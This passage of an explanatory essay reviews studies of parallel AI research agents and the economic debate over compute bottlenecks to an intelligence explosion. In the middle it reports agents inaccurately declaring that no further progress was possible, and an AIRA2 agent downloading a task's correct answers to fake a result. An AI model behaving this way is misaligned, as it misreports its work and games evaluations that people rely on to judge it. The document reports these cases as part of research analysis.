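In *Frontier-Eng*, Chi, Hong and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark has 47 engineering tasks, such as charging a battery quickly without damaging it or making a truss lighter. The agent starts with a working design and revises it repeatedly, and a simulator or similar program scores each version. On ten of the tasks, they gave the language model GPT-OSS-120B a total of 256 attempts, split them into independent chains and kept the best design from any chain. The scores are averages,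 scaled so that the best result on each task counts as 1.

| Independent chains | Attempts in each chain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that depth matters more than breadth when the number of attempts is fixed. But for a team that wants to save time, their results favor breadth. Four chains run in parallel finish in a quarter of the time that one long chain takes, with a score 1% lower, and 16 finish in a sixteenth of the time, with a score 9% lower.

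Another of their experiments, a single chain of 500 attempts on each of the 47 tasks, suggests why short chains do so well. The chance that attempt $t$ would set a new record was roughly proportional to $1/t$, and the typical task had seven improvements. The improvements also shrank, with the $k$th about $1/k$ as large as the first. Most of the progress therefore comes early enough for a short chain to include it.

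Pure chance would produce much the same number of improvements. If the agent learned nothing and made 500 independent attempts, attempt $t$ would be the best so far with probability $1/t$, and the expected number of records would be

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{500} \approx 6.8$$

The agent must have learned something from earlier attempts, because 16 chains did clearly worse than one, and independent attempts would give the same result however a team divided them. But the similarity suggests that this learning contributed less than one might expect from an agent that can read its whole history. The splitting experiment covers only ten tasks and one model, and Chi and colleagues don't give error margins for it, so the differences of 1% could easily be noise.

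### Agents that remember too much

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four separate agents on four tasks, including autoresearch. Both setups had the same total language model budget, between $20 and $40 per run, so each of the four agents had a quarter of it. The table shows the average of three runs.

| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with forgetting |
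|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (thousand points) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Code for a simulated processor (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle (score) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Autoresearch (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Four separate agents did better on three tasks and no better on autoresearch. Even on autoresearch, four agents that split the budget should reach the same score in about a quarter of the time if each has its own GPU.

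One long chain does badly partly because the agent starts making smaller changes and often gives up. At the start of the programming contest, agents changed around 100 lines of code at a time, but the single agent was soon changing only a few. On the processor task, the single agents produced nothing in 532 of 763 turns, nearly always because they declared that no further progress was possible. One said it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 cycles, but it later reached 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077.

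Tan and colleagues' remedy is to clear the agents' memory. Three times during a run, their team of four agents discards its conversations and all but its best solution, and every agent restarts from that solution. To test the effect of clearing memory on its own, they gave agents that had stopped improving at the programming contest another 30 attempts each. Single agents improved by 1.6% if they kept their memory and by 4.5% if it was cleared. Teams improved by 1.4% and 9.2%, respectively. Clearing memory also cost only about half as much, because a language model has to process a long conversation again at every step.

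On one task in *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), eight identical agents working separately ended with scores between 68 and 100, and more computing hardly narrowed the gap. Each agent seemed to settle early on one kind of solution, which Cai and colleagues call an "idea basin", and then refine it. Running several agents therefore improves the chance that one of them starts in a good basin.

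Their own method starts with four agents and continues with the best one. After one third of the budget, and again after two thirds, it copies the remaining agent's files to four agents with empty conversations and later keeps the best of the four. This resembles population-based training, except that agents inherit files instead of weights.

Cai and colleagues compared fork-and-flush with a single run and with the best of four separate runs on 13 tasks, giving each method the same budget. On a scale from each task's worst result to its best, the single run averaged 0.47, the best of four 0.54, and fork-and-flush 0.78. The best of four had a higher average than the single run on nine of the tasks, even though each of its runs was a quarter as long.

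If time is proportional to spending, fork-and-flush takes a little under half as long as a single run. In each of three rounds, the four copies run at the same time and each spends about 6% of the budget. The leading agent then spends the remaining 28% alone, so the total is $3 \times 6 + 28 = 46\%$ of the single run's time. The best of four would take only 25%, so a team in a hurry might still prefer it.

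Breadth accounts for only part of the gain. On 11 of the tasks, Cai and colleagues also tried clearing a single agent's conversation without making copies. Clearing alone raised the score from 0.45 to 0.55, copying alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. Part of the advantage of parallel agents in these studies may therefore come from each agent's shorter history, which a single agent can also get by starting a new conversation.

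Both studies used the same programming contest. Four separate agents beat one by 21% in Tan and colleagues' test, while Cai and colleagues' best-of-four scored 13% below the single run. The studies used different models and budgets, and scores varied so much between runs that neither difference is strong evidence for either approach.

### Sharing results without copying ideas

Parallel agents waste effort when they all try the same thing, as SpecBuild's independent agents presumably did. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tried to reduce this duplication by giving agents a shared record of every experiment, including failures, and a forum for criticising proposals before anyone runs them. Their usual team has three agents that analyse results and six that run experiments. By choosing better experiments, the team reached a score of about 0.978 on autoresearch after 34 experiments,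 while a single agent needed 65.

They then started both systems from a program that the team had already improved. The team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, and the single agent found none in 100. One of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting program, but another changed the order of two steps inside attention. That change was never tried by the single agent, which mostly adjusted settings that were already close to their best values. The comparison is not entirely fair, because both systems were allowed the same number of experiments but the team used more language model computing to plan them.

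Sharing helped much more on some tasks than on others. When each agent worked alone, the score fell from 0.924 to 0.435 on a task about communication between cells, but only from 0.867 to 0.853 on a task about drug side effects. On autoresearch, where lower is better, the score worsened from 0.9777 to 0.9833. Fixing the teams in advance worsened it by the same amount, even though those agents could still share everything, so how a team divides the work seems to matter as well as what its agents know.

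Sharing can also make agents more alike. Tan and colleagues cite research in which agents began to propose similar solutions as soon as they read one another's work in full. In their own tests, agents that could see one another's solutions were 13% ahead of separate agents on the grid puzzle before the first forgetting, but slightly behind on the programming contest. Sharing helped after the agents had forgotten. In one run, after a bold change to the processor code failed twice, an agent borrowed a small trick from another agent and cut the cycle count from 1,201 to 1,136. Tan and colleagues also describe Stateless Language Agents, a system that combines a shared record with fresh starts. An adviser without memory gives each experiment to an isolated worker, and the workers coordinate only through the record.

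AIRA2's workers get much of the benefit of sharing solutions, with little risk that they all try similar things. Each worker receives only one or two earlier solutions at a time, and different workers usually start from different solutions or change the same one in different ways. This may be why AIRA2 gains more from extra workers than systems whose agents see either none of each other's work or all of it.

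### More attempts, more lucky scores

A search with many attempts needs reliable scores, because the more solutions it scores, the more luck tends to inflate the highest score. If true quality and noise are both normally distributed and noise makes up half the variance in measured scores, the true quality of the top-scoring solution will on average be only half as far above the mean as its score is.

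AIRA2 shows that unreliable scoring can cancel the benefit of extra GPUs. In its normal setup, the agents train on 80% of the data. The central program uses 10% to guide the search and another 10% to make the final choice, and the agents never see the answers to either part. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tried letting agents score their own work, as earlier systems did. With eight GPUs, the average percentile at 24 hours was then 56.8 instead of 71.8, the same as one GPU achieved with reliable scoring, and it stayed there until the end of the run.

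In one case, a bug in an agent's code produced a perfect score whatever the model predicted. A search that accepts such a score will keep that solution as its best forever and build on it. A single agent can make the same mistake, but a large search is more likely to encounter such a bug, and sharing solutions then spreads it to every worker.

A large search is also more likely to find loopholes. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of 20 research tasks in a separate set, but its developers checked the code by hand and found that only six of those successes were clean. On a task about financial questions, the agent had downloaded the correct answers and looked them up.

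AutoScientists repeats an experiment with a different random seed if the improvement is small enough to be noise. This is sensible, but it adds a step to the chain. A team with spare machines could run both seeds at the start, which doubles the compute for every candidate but saves the extra round.

### When the agent is slower than the experiment

Extra GPUs speed up only the work that runs on GPUs. In AutoScientists, two GPUs made each autoresearch experiment 1.52 times as fast on average, and four made it 2.18 times as fast, because the agents still spent as much time reasoning. Amdahl's law implies from these speedups that about 30% of the time was sequential, so adding more GPUs could not make the process much more than three times as fast.

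AIRA2 avoids this limit by adding an agent with every GPU, so planning happens in parallel too. Its throughput grew roughly in proportion to the number of GPUs. The autoresearch experiment, with one agent and 16 GPUs, reached nine times the throughput of one GPU, and only because the agent planned whole grids of experiments together.

Agent overhead matters less when experiments take longer. An agent that needs one minute to plan each experiment can keep about five GPUs busy if each experiment runs for five minutes, and about 300 if each runs for five hours. Overhead should therefore be a minor problem for **near-frontier experiments**, meaning test runs large enough to take a noticeable share of a laboratory's compute.

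But with long experiments, even short chains are slow. In the Frontier-Eng test, 16 chains of 16 attempts came within 9% of one chain of 256. If each attempt were a ten-day training run, the single chain would take seven years. The 16 shorter chains would take more than five months, and the laboratory would need enough computing power to run all 16 at once.

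## The compute budget and the dispute over an intelligence explosion

In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Economists and AI researchers now disagree about whether AI systems that did all of an AI company's research would cause such an explosion. Much of the dispute is about whether the need to run experiments, which take computing power, would hold those systems back.

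### Where the money for compute goes

Developers spend a minority of their research compute on the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), about a tenth of that went to these runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

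| Company | Period | R&D compute ($ million) | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Companies behind the leaders should be able to copy what works and spend less on experiments. MiniMax's share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Processors are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

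The OpenAI figure is rough. It comes from press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also had to estimate the cost of each final run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per processor per hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, which is most of the total for final runs.

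Budgets have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute for serving customers. Less is known about how the largest laboratories divide such sums. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of the laboratories' compute goes to running AI researchers, as opposed to the experiments.

### A hundred large experiments at once

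The 2024 figures give some idea of how many experiments a leading laboratory can afford to run in parallel. If a near-frontier experiment needs 1% of the compute of GPT-4.5's final run, it costs about $3.9 million. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI didn't spend on final runs would have paid for about 1,150 of these experiments in a year, or nearly 100 at a time if each lasted a month. The true number must have been lower, because that money also paid for other work.

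Suppose a laboratory gives 1% of its cluster to each of 100 experiments, and each experiment has four possible results that call for different next steps. By the earlier branching formula, covering every branch takes 85 runs for four steps and 341 for five. The laboratory can therefore cover four steps at once, and a cluster ten times larger would let it cover five if the experiments stayed the same size. If training the frontier model also took ten times as much compute, the laboratory could again run only 100 near-frontier experiments at once and cover four steps.

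Covering every branch may not be the fastest way to use the machines, since the laboratory could give each experiment more of them instead. Suppose an experiment takes 30 days on 1% of the cluster. OpenAI Five learned about 2.5 times as fast with eight times the machines. If that relationship held up to a hundredfold increase, the experiment would run 7.6 times as fast on the whole cluster and finish in about four days. The laboratory could then complete seven steps in a month by running one experiment at a time, compared with four by covering every branch. A hundredfold increase is a big extrapolation from an eightfold one, and the time for analysis would reduce the advantage. But the estimate suggests that a laboratory should first use extra machines to shorten its experiments, and turn to full speculation only when that stops working.

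### Trammell's three cases

A factory with twice the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as much, by doing everything twice. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that research has no such guarantee, because discovering the same thing twice is worth little more than discovering it once. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine it.

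The usual economic models include diminishing returns to research, but they still allow technology to advance at any speed with enough researchers, which Trammell finds implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improving it takes several rounds of changes and tests.

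He therefore adds another ingredient, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once. A simulator that can test many factory layouts at the same time is one example, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents is another. In its simplest form, the idea is

$$\text{effective research} = \min(R, P)$$

where $R$ is the research effort available and $P$ is the most that current tools can put to use. If a company has a million AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until the tools improve. What happens after automation then depends on how quickly $P$ grows:

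| Growth of parallelization technology | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | The usual models still apply, including any explosion |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |

Trammell thinks $P$ has usually grown quickly enough for a shortage of researchers to matter more. Automation could change that by multiplying researchers much faster than before. It may also make coordination easier, since copies of an AI system can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But the copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

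Meta's AIRA2 may be a small example of such a ceiling, since going from four workers to eight made little difference in the end, while letting them share results helped.

Coordination and serial depth both limit $P$. Better agent software might improve coordination within months, but it can't shorten a training run. Trammell argues that evidence about how fast algorithms have improved isn't enough to predict an explosion. He doesn't claim that either limit will prevent one.

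### Compute and thinking as complements

Other sceptics think the company would run out of compute first. AI research needs both thinking and experiments, so multiplying only the thinking would leave a growing queue of good ideas with no machines to test them on. One researcher Forethought interviewed said such a backlog already existed.

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, disagrees with this view but sets it out in economic terms. Suppose compute $K$, thinking $L$ and the pace of software progress $Y$ all equal 1 today, and

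$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number $\rho$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ is below zero and compute stays fixed, even unlimited thinking can't raise the pace above $2^{-1/\rho}$. The table also shows the pace with 900 times as much thinking, as in Forethought's scenario.

| $\rho$ | Pace with 900 times the thinking | Maximum pace |
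|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | No limit |

Economists' estimates from other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI have used a value of about −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion based only on software would soon fizzle out. The guesses from Forethought's interviews, 2 to 20 times the present pace, fit almost any value between −1 and −0.07. (The comparison is loose, because compute keeps growing in Forethought's scenario.)

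Davidson thinks $\rho$ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, and that differences within this range hardly matter early in an intelligence explosion. This seems to understate their effect, because with a thousand times as much thinking, progress at −0.2 would already be only a third as fast as at 0.

### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson gives several reasons why AI research may be less constrained than manufacturing. The estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, and nobody knows whether the formula still works when the ratio changes a thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six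 times.

Better researchers could stop failing experiments early, avoid subtle bugs and choose more informative tests. They could also run smaller experiments, as Greg Yang's team did with μTransfer, and work more on improvements that need little compute, such as the software that lets a model use tools.

Davidson also argues that the relevant input is the number of experiments, not the amount of compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs would then grow during an explosion, even if the company bought no new hardware.

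In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt adds that compute for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, while the number of frontier researchers has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If thinking and compute were poor substitutes, he argues, the shortage of people should have become a severe bottleneck by now, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their money on compute. Another commenter replies that compute has also become far cheaper relative to wages, so companies would buy more of it anyway.

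Greenblatt's other argument is a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's machines but is staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly, the best of whom is only as good as OpenAI's median researcher. This company would probably make much slower progress than OpenAI. If slower, weaker researchers would hold a company back that much, faster and better ones should help by a similar amount, unless the benefit of speed and skill happens to stop at exactly the human level.

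### The number of near-frontier experiments

A more careful sceptic can accept most of this and say that what is scarce is large experiments. If a laboratory has total compute $C$, its biggest training run uses $F$, and a near-frontier experiment uses 1% of $F$, then the number it can afford is

$$E = \frac{100\,C}{F}$$

Better algorithms don't raise this number if the laboratory uses them to train a better model with the same compute.

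Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn enough from ever smaller experiments. He also thinks that if the objection were right, algorithmic progress would already have slowed. It hasn't, even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

But the number may not have fallen within each laboratory. As one commenter points out, a company that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million could still put half its training compute into 500 experiments at 0.1% of full size. Davidson thinks the largest runs now take a bigger share of a laboratory's compute than in 2015, but he isn't confident. He also accepts that Greenblatt's historical argument is weaker against this version of the objection, because the number of near-frontier experiments,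 unlike total compute, hasn't grown enormously.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily companies can replace compute with labour by looking at how their spending responds to prices. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is deciding which price to use, because a unit of compute has become much cheaper while a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive.

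Whether small experiments can replace large ones depends on what researchers want to discover. One of Forethought's interviewees thought training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that tested the idea only on small models could have rejected it.

An estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that this is a wider problem. They estimate that pretraining efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models but 2.5 a year at frontier scale. Over five years, that would reduce the compute needed for training about eightfold for small models and almost 100-fold for frontier models. Experiments on small models would therefore have shown only a fraction of the benefit at frontier scale. Researchers may not have needed frontier-size experiments to find these improvements, though, because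 a series of medium-sized runs might have revealed the trend.

### Can an explosion wait for training runs?

Davidson concedes that serial depth is a separate problem, which Greenblatt's history of growing compute does not address. But he doubts that the limit is severe, because no other science seems to have reached a point where more research effort was useless. Trammell could reply that no other science has had to absorb so many new researchers so quickly.

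The two sides may also mean different things by an explosion. Davidson defines it as a 100,000-fold increase in **effective training compute** within a year, without new hardware. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. He puts the chance of this happening despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. Estimates of recent algorithmic progress range from 3 to 10 times a year, so such an increase would mean at least five years of progress, and perhaps more than ten, in a single year.

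If every new generation of AI needs a 90-day training run, only four generations fit in a year, and each would have to be about 18 times as efficient as the last. A company could instead use each improvement to train an equally capable model in less time. If efficiency doubles and training time halves with each generation, the runs take 90 days, then 45, then 22.5, and so on, for a total of less than 180 days no matter how many there are.

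In practice, setup and evaluation would limit how far the runs could shrink, and a company would want better models as well as cheaper ones. Still, serial depth seems to hinder progress much more when each generation is made more capable through another full-size run than when the aim is to make existing abilities cheaper.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole feedback loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms, and those algorithms produce better AI. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their main model, this happens if

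$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

Here $r$ is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. $e$ is the percentage increase in research effort from 1% better AI, and $c$ is the percentage improvement in AI from 1% better algorithms.

They then use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Progress would sustain its own acceleration, leading to an intelligence explosion, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, although it seems to be rising.

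Two of them, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, call these numbers very loose and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Even if the estimate passed 15%, the acceleration might not last. For example, AI might be best at improving software that already runs at half its maximum possible speed and so can only become twice as fast. Experiments could also become a bottleneck later, and it's impossible to tell how soon from today's 9%.

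Compute can also grow, because better AI brings in money to buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a simulation. Growth becomes explosive within six years if software research is fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors is automated too. Bottlenecks don't change this result if further tasks are automated fast enough. But Trammell says that none of the models economists and forecasters have used so far includes parallelization technology, which he regards as the missing ingredient, so the result may depend on it.

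More data may not settle the dispute. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts agreed that an explosion was possible but not on how likely it was. Each side could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, some people saw a basic limit to their intelligence, while others blamed poor software that would soon be fixed. Likewise, if AI takes over more research tasks, sceptics can say that it has only done the easy ones.

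### Measuring depth, compute and proxies separately

People on both sides say that experiments are the bottleneck, but they may mean quite different things:

| Disagreement | People who disagree | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Depth: how many experiments have to wait for earlier results | Trammell and Davidson | Keep the agents and total GPU-hours the same and change the number of rounds |
| Compute: how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments | Epoch AI's earlier researchers, and Davidson and Greenblatt | Change the number or quality of agents and the GPU-hours separately |
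| Proxies: how well small experiments predict large ones | Defenders of near-frontier experiments, and Davidson | Count how many improvements found on small models still help at full size |

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same research problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. The fixed period matters because, in a long project, progress also slows as the easy improvements run out.

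This would be a good test of coordination, but it would need additions to separate the three disagreements. If every new agent comes with its own GPU, as in AIRA2, nobody can tell whether the extra thinking or the extra compute helped, so the researchers would have to run some groups with a fixed number of GPUs. They would also have to limit how often the agents see results, since a large group may do well just because it completes more rounds. The Frontier-Eng experiment, which divided 256 attempts into shorter chains, was an early version of this test of depth.

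Only the large laboratories can show whether small experiments are a good guide to frontier models, because no test on NanoGPT can. They would need to publish how often their small-scale improvements still work in a full-size run. Cunningham and colleagues also ask them to publish how much compute they spend on experiments in each area, and Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for human-designed experiments with the compute used for AI-designed ones.

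Those figures would be a poor measure of depth. A laboratory could measure depth by recording which earlier results each experiment relied on, then finding the longest chain of dependent experiments behind a finished model and how long that chain took.
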